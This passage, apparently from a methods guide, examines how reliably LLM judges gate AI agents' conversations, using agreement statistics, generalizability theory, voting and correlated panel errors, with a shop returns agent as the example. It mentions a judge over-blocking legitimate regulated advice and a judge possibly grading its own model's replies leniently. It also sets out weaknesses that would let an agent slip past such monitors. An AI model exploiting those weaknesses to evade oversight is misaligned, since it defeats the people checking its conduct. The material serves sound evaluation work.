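The subject of a conversation also affects whether judges agree. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose judges each answer six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o-mini's replies to two groups of requests. The first group contained 56 requests concerning violence, crime and other overt harm. The second contained 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

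The table gives the agreement between judges on the English replies. The first number in each cell is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The percentage is the raw agreement:

| Question about the reply | Violence and other overt harm | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
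| Is the reply helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Is the reply safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Does it allow for the user's culture? | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether advice was safe, which is no more than chance would predict. Most judges called nearly everything safe, so they would often have agreed whatever the advice said.

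Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not advise people in regulated fields. Either the other five judges repeated the same false pass hundreds of times, or Haiku repeated a false block. The study had no gold labels, so it could not determine which. A shop or a bank would have to decide in its written policy whether such advice is allowed, because rerunning the judges would not answer that question.

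Leniency also depended on whether the judge was classifying users' requests or the replies to them. Haiku classified 73% of the requests for advice and decisions as safe, compared with 13% for Gemma and 81% for Llama. Because Haiku was lenient on requests but strict on replies, a team could not correct it by adding a fixed amount to its scores.

GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict on every piece of advice in all six languages tested. It would look perfectly consistent in a rerun test, but so would a program that always gave the same verdict without reading the advice. GPT-4o-mini had also written the replies it judged, so the result could reflect leniency towards its own work, but the study did not test this.

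The difference between the two groups may have less to do with the subject than it seems. GPT-4o-mini refused most of the requests about overt harm or answered them with standard disclaimers, and judges can easily agree that a refusal is safe. They might have disagreed more about detailed answers to the same requests.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi, and found that the model was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. It passed one English reply that lacked a warning but failed the Hindi translation for the same omission. This evidence comes from only one judge and a small sample, but the shop should still test its own judge for this fault, because it wants the judge to detect when a confirmation never happened.

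### Where judges agree with people

Judges can do much better than this. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models on 534 labelled items. The tasks included recognising harmful advice, personal information, malicious code and damage to a brand's reputation. They scored each judge with F1, which combines precision with the share of unwanted items the judge finds, and is 1 for a perfect judge. GPT-4o reached 0.96 when prompted to reason step by step, and several open models also did well.

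The best judges were also consistent. Over five runs at temperature zero, each of the 12 that reached the final stage gave matching verdicts at least 95.5% of the time. The researchers also had six models review their own verdicts and correct any mistakes. This made the results worse in nearly every case, though only slightly for GPT-4o, so self-review evidently did not remove the original errors.

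One person labelled all the items. They were single exchanges in English, and only 34 concerned jailbreaks. About half the items were unacceptable, which makes precision higher than it would be if unacceptable items were rare. If only one conversation in 100 were unsafe, a judge that correctly classified 96% of safe conversations and 96% of unsafe ones would have a precision of about 20%.

The type of judge probably explains part of the gap between these results and the near-chance accuracy under attack. Biskupski and Kleber also tested five specialised models, including Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges in the attack study. On average, each did worse than a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5 7B. Most were trained to detect fixed categories of harm and adapted poorly to new criteria, although one of them, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen in four of the six categories it was designed for.

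The type of material probably matters too, since the attack study used replies that had already triggered another judge. Neither study tested a recent general-purpose judge on such replies, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

Newer models may also make far fewer mistakes. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many errors models could find in research papers that evaluate public policies. Early in 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%. The 99% figure is for papers with a single error and does not account for false alarms, which the researchers measured on an earlier model. Finding a mistake in a research paper also differs from applying a safety policy. But the improvement is large enough that results for judges from 2024 are weak evidence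 about today's judges.

### When a judge is the more valid check

The shop's database rule catches none of the returns that the agent records correctly without asking the customer. A judge could improve on this without being 96% accurate, but it must distinguish confirmed returns from unconfirmed ones. A judge that blocked 57% of the unconfirmed returns and 43% of the confirmed ones would be as accurate as the judges in the attack study, and would mostly add delays.

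To find out whether its judge does better than the rule, the team needs people to label conversations from its own agent under its current policy, including some with difficult or dishonest customers. It can then run both on these conversations. The team can call the judge "more valid" if its false passes and false blocks together do less harm than the rule's.

The team should also edit some transcripts, because labels alone won't show whether the judge is right for the wrong reason. Deleting the customer's confirmation should turn a pass into a fail, while adding an apology should not change the verdict. If the agent and the judge use the same model or related ones, the team should include conversations handled by staff or by an unrelated model, to check whether the judge grades the agent more leniently.

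Testing a judge on more edited transcripts gives a tighter limit on how often it could be missing errors. If the judge catches all of 34 deleted confirmations, it could still be missing about 8% of such cases in general (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If it catches all of 100, the upper end falls to about 3%.

A good result would apply only to the judge, the policy and the kind of conversation the team tested. If the shop later lets its agent recommend payment plans, tests with deleted confirmations won't show whether the judge can recognise unsafe financial advice. The team would need new labels from people who know the rules on lending.

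## How to measure a judge's reliability

Rerunning the shop's judge on saved transcripts measures only the error that comes from differences between runs. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, separates the error by source. These sources, called facets, include the run, the wording and the judge model. The separate estimates can then be used to predict how much the total error would fall with more runs, wordings or models.

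### Choosing what to measure

The team first chooses the object of measurement, the thing whose differences the scores should reflect. For a gate that decides on single conversations, the object is the conversation. If the team wants to compare two versions of its agent, the object is the version, and the conversations become a facet because a different sample of customers would have produced different scores.

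The choice of what to measure affects which remedies work. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) takes the system under test as the object of measurement and points out that scoring more items doesn't reduce the advantage a system gets from a judge that favours it, as a judge swayed by apologies might. Only adding judges can reduce that advantage, and only if they don't share the preference.

The team then lists the facets and decides which alternatives it would accept for each. A new wording has to express the same policy, because one that adds a criterion measures something else.

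### A worked example

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for language researchers, demonstrates the method on artificial data. The data imitate requests from 120 learners of English, each asking a professor for more time. In the simulation, three models score how appropriate each request is from 0 to 5, five times under each of four wordings of the instructions, for a total of 7,200 scores. Because Kishore generated the scores from chosen variances, they illustrate the calculation but provide no evidence about how real judges behave.

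The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + response + wording + model + interactions + run

An interaction is the part of a score that the separate effects don't explain. Suppose one model usually gives scores half a point higher than another, but scores a particular response two points higher. The extra point and a half is the interaction between response and model.

To estimate the variances, the software starts with the spread of the five runs under identical conditions, which gives the run-to-run variance. An average of five runs still contains a fifth of that variance, so the software subtracts this fifth before it attributes the remaining differences to wordings, models and their interactions. The results are:

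| Source | Meaning | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Real differences between requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Wording | Some wordings are harsher | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model | Some models are harsher | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Response × wording | Wordings rank requests differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Response × model | Models rank requests differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wording × model | A wording is harsher with some models | 0.009 | 0.5% |
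| Response × wording × model | Three-way interaction | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run | Variation between reruns | 0.108 | 6.7% |

There are two kinds of error, depending on how the team will use the scores. Relative error contains only the parts that can change the ranking of responses. Absolute error also includes harshness, which moves all the scores up or down together. For a single call, with one wording, one model and one run:

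relative error = 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386

absolute error = 0.386 + 0.053 + 0.077 + 0.009 = 0.525

Each has its own coefficient:

generalizability = response variance / (response variance + relative error) = 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74

dependability = response variance / (response variance + absolute error) = 1.089 / 1.614 = 0.67

A gate with a fixed pass mark needs the dependability coefficient. In Kishore's data, the harshest model gives an average score of 2.41 and the most lenient 2.97. With a pass mark of 3, a request that earns 3.2 from the lenient model would typically earn about 2.6 from the harsh one and fail, even if both models rank the requests identically. In Guo's data, two versions of Claude Opus ranked papers similarly but accepted very different shares of them.

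To plan a larger design, the team divides each error variance by the number of conditions it will average over. The response × model variance, for instance, is divided by the number of models, and the run variance by the total number of calls. Kishore's projections include:

| Wordings | Models | Runs of each | Calls per response | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
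| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Four calls spread over two wordings and two models give higher generalizability than five runs of one prompt. With one wording and one model, no number of reruns could raise generalizability above 0.80, because the interactions would remain.

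Yet a rerun test of any single configuration would have looked excellent, with agreement of 0.91 to 0.94 between runs, because the quirks of one wording and one model are counted as real differences between responses. The coefficients for the 12-call design likewise rise to 0.98 and 0.96 if the team treats its three models as a fixed panel, but they then no longer support claims about other models.

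For a gate, converting the absolute error into points may be more useful, because that figure does not depend on how varied the responses are. The standard error is 0.72 points for a single call (the square root of 0.525) and 0.34 points for the 12-call design. A team could have a person review any score within one standard error of the pass mark.

The harshness estimates are very uncertain because they come from only four wordings and three models. The 95% interval for the model variance runs from 0.020 to 4.136. This makes the dependability coefficient, which is the one to use for a gate, less certain than the generalizability coefficient. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, which are easy to write.

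Kishore also built in a fault that neither coefficient detects. The simulated models add 0.23 points to a response's score for each standard deviation of length. Their averaged scores still correlate 0.88 with the human scores, and the effect of length counts as real variance between responses. Kishore detected the fault only by testing whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length.

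### Variance in a real safety test

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the same theory to AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Three judges classified 141 replies from four models as safe or unsafe, under several wordings and over repeated runs. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score. Their disagreements about particular replies added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge added 12.4%. Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

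Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, but would require nine times as many judge calls. Increasing this to five wordings and eight runs per judge would reduce the error by only another 5%, and would require 120 times as many calls as using one wording and one judge.

These shares describe the error in an average over 141 replies, where most of the run-to-run noise cancels out. A gate that decides on one transcript is subject to all of that noise, which Messing notes is large for individual replies. About 94% of the replies were clearly safe, so most of the disagreement was over a few borderline cases.

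The results also depend on the task. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), seven models and two trained people scored 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. The people were more reliable overall, and the models, which are now old, did better on stories than on replies to emails. So the shop would have to estimate the variances on its own transcripts.

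### Internal consistency does not describe the judge

A team with one judge and one prompt may want to use statistics that need only one set of verdicts, with no labels or reruns. Zhu tested three of these on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Zhu wrote 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, and assembled 210 short answers. Each answer contained a random selection of the claims for its question, and often a misleading sentence in place of a missing claim. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every claim without human labellers. The judge answered yes or no for each claim. Its verdicts were readable for 180 of the 210 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

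The first statistic, KR-20, measures the internal consistency of a yes-or-no checklist:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

K is the number of lines, and p is the share of answers that get a yes on a given line. If the lines are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of p(1 − p) and KR-20 is zero. If answers that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others, the totals vary more and KR-20 approaches 1.

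KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free labels, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. The value was low because Zhu chose the claims in each answer almost independently. The average correlation between lines was therefore only 0.098, which by itself gives a KR-20 of 0.52.

The close match was partly luck. If the judge had made the same number of errors at random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. But its errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which made the checklist lines agree more and pushed the coefficient back up.

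In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in their number of claims. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457 on a varied set of answers, slightly higher than the 0.451 of a judge with a 10% error rate on a less varied set.

### Two statistics that resemble accuracy

The other two statistics involve the pass mark, so they look more relevant to a gate. The dependability index, written Φ(λ) for a pass mark λ, compares two distances:

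Φ(λ) = average squared distance of true scores from λ / average squared distance of observed scores from λ

This ratio differs from the probability of a correct decision. Suppose every true score is exactly one point from the pass mark and the random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The index is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50, but the gate's decision matches the true score about 84% of the time.

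Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist lines as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the probability that an answer's result matches the one it would get on the whole pool. This suits an examination board that writes new questions every year. The shop's returns policy, however, is not a sample from a longer policy, and the team wants to know whether the judge applied the clauses it was given.

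Zhu computed both statistics on the judge's verdicts and on the error-free labels, for which the true accuracy is 1:

| Pass mark | Judge's actual accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), error-free labels | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
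| 7 of 10 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

At a pass mark of 4 or 5, the judge scores higher on both statistics than a scorer that never makes a mistake. The statistics understate accuracy here, but they could also overstate it, because neither uses gold labels and a judge that repeats the same error under all conditions is still scored as consistent.

### Labels or varied wordings

Zhu proposes collecting gold labels or varying the judge's instructions. With labels, a team can report how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The overall error rate of 4.72% doesn't show this leniency. At these error rates, a judge applying a safety checklist that requires every step would pass a conversation missing one step about one time in ten.

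Labels also show where the judge's errors are. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team could begin by rewriting those five.

The team must also decide how to count unreadable verdicts. At a pass mark of five, Haiku's decisions were right for 92.8% of the 180 answers with readable verdicts. Counting the 30 unreadable verdicts as errors lowers the figure to 79.5% of all 210 answers.

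A team without labels can give the judge several equivalent wordings and estimate how much its scores vary between them. Zhu tried this only in simulation. In one case, the simulated judge always gave the same score under the same wording, so a rerun test would have given a perfect reliability score. Varying the wording gave an average dependability of 0.865. But with only three wordings, the middle 90% of simulated studies gave estimates from 0.667 to 0.988.

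Labels are worth the extra effort for a gate because varying the wording cannot reveal a mistake that the judge makes under every wording. Zhu's error rates should not be applied to other judges, because they come from one model and 13 questions. The task was also mostly to spot whether a given sentence appeared in an answer, which is easier than deciding whether an agent followed a policy.

### Item response theory

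Examination boards use item response theory to estimate candidates' ability while allowing for differences between questions. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi and colleagues treat each text that a judge scores as a candidate and each wording of the judge's prompt as a question. Their model gives the probability that a text scores at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

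Here θ is the quality of the text, b is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and a is how sharply the wording separates better texts from worse ones. A text one unit above the threshold has an 88% chance of scoring k or more if a is 2, but only a 62% chance if a is 0.5. Each wording has its own a and its own thresholds, so the model can distinguish a harsh wording from one that discriminates poorly. However, θ is quality as the judge perceives it, and includes any bias that all the wordings share.

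The researchers gave seven models the original prompt and versions of it with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They calculated marginal reliability, the share of variance in the estimated qualities that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates.

Zhu's objection to the study's minimum of 0.7 applies because marginal reliability, like KR-20, depends on how varied the texts are. The study's own results also count against the threshold. When GPT-4o rated how natural dialogues sounded, the same model had a marginal reliability of 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. On a yes-or-no question about whether the dialogues were understandable, none of the seven models exceeded 0.53. Safety gates often use yes-or-no questions about conversations that are nearly all safe, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 could reject a good judge.

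High marginal reliability can be equally misleading. When the models judged images, it was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation between their scores and people's was close to zero. The method is more useful for comparing prompts, which a team can do before it has collected any labels. More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to small changes in wording.

### When informed people disagree

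Zhu's labels were correct by construction, but labels for a safety policy come from people, who may disagree even when they know the policy well. If six of ten experts label a conversation unsafe, a judge's label can match at most six of theirs. Teams usually reduce such votes to a single majority label, which counts "unsafe" as completely right and "safe" as completely wrong, even though four experts chose "safe".

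Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study a related problem that arises even with a single labeller. A labeller may find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable but have to choose one. The label then reflects how that person settles doubtful cases, and a judge may settle them differently.

Suppose 60 of the shop's conversations are clearly safe, 10 are clearly unsafe, and the policy supports either verdict on another 30. The labellers call all 30 safe. A cautious judge gets every clear case right but calls the 30 unsafe, so it agrees with the labels 70% of the time. A judge that calls everything safe agrees 90% of the time, even though it misses every clearly unsafe conversation.

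The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices, where people must pick a single rating, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the researchers' method, which lets people select every rating they consider reasonable. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and the size of the performance gap depends on those assumptions.

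Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling labellers how to settle doubtful cases. The shop could decide, for example, whether "I suppose so" counts as confirming a return, and give the same rule to the labellers and the judge. The gate has to count such replies as confirmation or not, though sharing a rule doesn't prove that the rule is right. When the team can't write a clear rule, labellers can mark every verdict they find reasonable. If the team already has forced-choice labels, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit.

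The team can then report false passes and false blocks on the clear cases, where agreement with the labellers is evidence that the judge is correct. On disputed cases, agreement shows only that the judge settles doubts the way the labellers do, and whoever owns the policy has to decide whether it should.

Experts can also agree on something that matters little. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much each teacher's pupils learned over the year. Models that agreed more with the observers were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many were worse.

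Hardy and Kim also used generalizability theory to analyse the gap between the models' ratings and the pupils' progress. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in that gap, and the models tended to be wrong about the same lessons. Some of the rest must be noise, because a year's learning depends on much more than one stretch of one lesson. The shop can check a more direct outcome, because some customers will dispute returns they never confirmed. Others won't notice or bother to complain, so a lack of disputes would be weak evidence that the judge is right.

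## What repeated runs and panels can remove

When a judge is inconsistent, teams often run it several times and take a vote, or add judges built on other models. Voting removes mistakes that vary between runs or judges, but not mistakes they share.

### Majority votes on easy and hard conversations

Suppose the shop's judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time on nine conversations in ten, and 70% of the time on the tenth. A single run is then wrong on (0.9 × 10%) + (0.1 × 70%) = 16% of conversations. If the runs on any one conversation are independent, taking the majority verdict gives these error rates:

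| Runs | Easy conversations | Hard conversations | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 78% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 84% | 9.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 87% | 9.0% |
| 25 | 0.0% | 98% | 9.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |

A majority vote over five runs removes almost all the errors on easy conversations, because at least three runs would have to be wrong at once. On hard conversations, each run is more likely to be wrong than right, so voting makes the wrong verdict even more likely. Beyond seven runs, the overall error rate rises again, towards 10%. A rerun test would show improvement instead, because the verdicts become steadier with every added run. Yagubyan's estimate that a majority needs 11 runs likewise describes only how quickly the verdict becomes steady.

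Running a judge a few times can still be worthwhile. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority verdict of three runs matched human judgments more often than a single run did on average. For two of the models, it also did better than the best of the three runs. Switching off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but lowered accuracy, so a team that can run the judge three times may do better to take the majority verdict than to set the temperature to zero.

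Yang and colleagues found much smaller gains from voting. On deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Errors in repeated runs were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The correlation in the shop example is only 0.24, so the judges in Yang's study had far less random error for voting to remove.

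Yang and colleagues also predicted the accuracy of each vote from a model in which the chance of error varies smoothly from item to item. These predictions were off by at most two percentage points, while those made by treating runs as independent were typically off by eight or nine. A team can therefore estimate the correlation from a few runs on labelled transcripts and work out whether more runs would help.

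### Panels of different models

One might expect model judges from different companies to make different mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent model judges' errors are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from their most common label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

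If every two judges' errors have a correlation of r, k votes reduce the error variance only as much as this smaller number of independent votes would:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli's panel of nine judges is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The Spearman-Brown formula has the same denominator, but its r measures agreement due to real differences between items, while the correlation here measures shared mistakes.

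Kohli repeated the test on three other collections and compared the panel's majority with its most accurate member:

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relations between sentences, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
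| Choosing the better of two replies | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of correctness than it might seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those 319. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes. Using models from different companies helped little. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models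 tend to have more strongly correlated errors, which may explain these results.

The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to panels, because a team needs gold labels to know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Panels can also beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, which outperformed each one alone. The 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

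Newer judges also share errors. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, choose the better reply in pairs that users had already voted on. The ranking of nine systems by the judges' majority vote correlated with the users' ranking at 0.78, while the rankings from the two best single judges each correlated at 0.89. Three cheaper judges all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of pairs, but this would have happened on only 3.5% if their errors had been independent.

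The judges may have been right even when they all disagreed with the vote, because each pair had only one user's vote. If that user had unusual taste, good judges would all disagree with the vote. When Han and Kim combined the votes to ask which of two systems users preferred, the three judges shared only one wrong answer in 23.

In the same experiment, GPT-6 Luna reached 14 clear conclusions about which system was better, and only seven were right. Requiring a second judge to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, but gave no answer for the other 15 comparisons. Pairing two judges that were each right on 22 of 23 comparisons didn't help, because both got the same one wrong. A panel can protect a team from one bad judge, but without labels the team can't tell whether it has a bad judge.

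### When failures are rare

The shop's judge in the first worked example had a precision of about 8% when one conversation in 100 was unsafe. Many safety failures are rarer. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, and a judge catches 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. In 100,000 conversations it raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so its precision is 4.5%.

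The team could flag a conversation only if three runs all fail it. If the runs make independent errors, they catch 0.95³, or 86%, of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flag 0.02³, or eight in a million, of the safe ones. But some safe conversations may trigger a false alarm on every run, perhaps because the agent uses a phrase that the judge always misreads. The table shows how much this matters:

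| Rule | Unsafe caught (of 100) | Safe flagged (of 99,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| All three fail, errors independent | 86 | 1 | 99% |
| All three fail, 1 in 20 false alarms always recurs | 86 | 101 | 46% |
| All three fail, half of false alarms always recur | 86 | 999 | 8% |
| All three fail, every false alarm recurs | 86 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Any of three fails, errors independent | 100 | 5,875 | 1.7% |

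When a judge's misses vary between runs, requiring every run to flag a conversation always lowers detection, but it may hardly improve precision. The team can check this by rerunning the judge on conversations it has wrongly flagged.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour before it happens. Because failures are rare, it recalculates precision as if 8% of cases were harmful. No model met even its lenient standard of missing at most 25% of harmful cases with a precision of at least 70%. A team that needs only the total number of failures can correct its count for the judge's error rates, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) discusses, but the correction doesn't show which flagged cases are real failures.

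Some judges have the opposite fault and rarely reject outputs. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that judges accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. They therefore recommend a minority veto, which rejects an output if at least 4 of 14 judges reject it. If each judge caught 25% of invalid outputs independently, a majority of the 14 would catch about 1% of them, while the veto would catch 48%. The veto would reject about 0.2% of valid outputs. Shared errors would make both of the veto's figures worse.

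### Unanimous panels at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used unanimity to reduce false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 judges that each check for one fault, such as mishandling a pupil's distress, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. The judges work after the fact and send suspicious replies to analysts. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations and confirmed only 6% of them.

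The team ran most of the judges up to five times with the same model and instructions, and raised an alarm only if every run failed the reply. The runs stop as soon as one passes the reply, so judging most replies takes little more compute than a single call. Split verdicts go on a separate, less urgent list. The team also chose a model for each judge and rewrote many of the instructions so that a judge fails a reply only for a clear problem that affects the reply as a whole. Three phrases of praise, for example, had been enough to fail a reply for flattery. Under the new instructions, the praise also has to crowd out the teaching.

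On 2,482 artificial test cases, alarms fell from 4,002 to 88, while alarms confirmed by reviewers rose from 24 to 43. Precision therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new judges also caught all 570 flagrant failures in a second artificial set, which had 12 to 79 examples per judge. For the judge with only 12, that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, but their records suggest that the new instructions mattered most. They first moved three judges from one run to three without changing the instructions, and those judges' alarms fell by about 40%. If panels had removed 40% of the false alarms everywhere and nothing else had changed, precision would have reached only about 1%. Alarms from the reading-level judge, one of five that still use a single run, fell from 11.3% of cases to none.

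The 40% figure also implies that most of the false alarms recurred on every run. Each of the three judges had flagged fewer than 2% of cases, so three runs with independent errors would have removed nearly all of their false alarms. Only different instructions or a different model could remove the recurring ones.

The precision figures need some caution. Reviewers used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier alarms but read all the later ones, and the team tuned its judges on the same cases it used to measure the improvement. At least 30 of the 43 confirmed failures were malformed or cut-off replies, some of which a deterministic check could probably have caught. The flagrant examples can't show what was lost by softening the instructions, because the team had removed every borderline case from that set.

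Rohlfs and colleagues say that their unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that moderates conversations as they happen. The rule would also be wrong for the shop's gate if false passes are the main concern. A judge that catches a missing confirmation in 80% of runs would catch it in all five runs only 33% of the time. The shop could instead send any conversation with a split verdict to a person.

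### Judges that abstain

A more systematic way to use people is to let the judge decide only when it is confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the confidence threshold so that the judge's accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. Their judges compare two replies, but the calculation also works for a pass or a fail:

1. People label a calibration set of, for example, 500 cases, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each.
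2. The team starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, using the exact binomial distribution to allow for luck.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the upper limit exceeds the target.

Suppose a team wants 90% confidence that disagreement is at most 10%. If 200 cases clear a threshold and the judge is wrong on 12 of them (6%), the upper confidence limit is about 9% and the threshold is acceptable. If the judge is wrong on 16 (8%), the limit is about 11% and the team has to keep a stricter threshold.

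The guarantee holds for any method of scoring confidence, but a poor method makes the judge abstain more often. Jung and colleagues found that models' own probabilities were overconfident. They got better confidence scores by showing the judge examples of different people's choices, asking it to predict the verdict, and averaging its answers over several sets of examples. They also used models in sequence, with a cheap model deciding the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to a stronger one.

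The sequence of judges decided 55.7% of cases when the target was 90% agreement on summaries of online posts, and it met that target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing the threshold from GPT-4's raw error rate, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The remaining 44% of cases would go to people, who may also find them hard. In a separate test on chatbot replies, people agreed with one another 82% of the time on cases where the judges abstained and 90% of the time on cases the judges decided.

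Later methods let the judge decide more cases but offer a weaker guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of replies in both orders, so that a preference for the first reply lowers the judge's confidence. With a 10% error target, the judge decided between 25% and 98% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The guarantee applies only to the average over possible calibration sets, so a team with an unlucky set could exceed the target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search before the judge abstains on a question of fact. The shop could similarly fetch the customer's order history before asking a member of staff.

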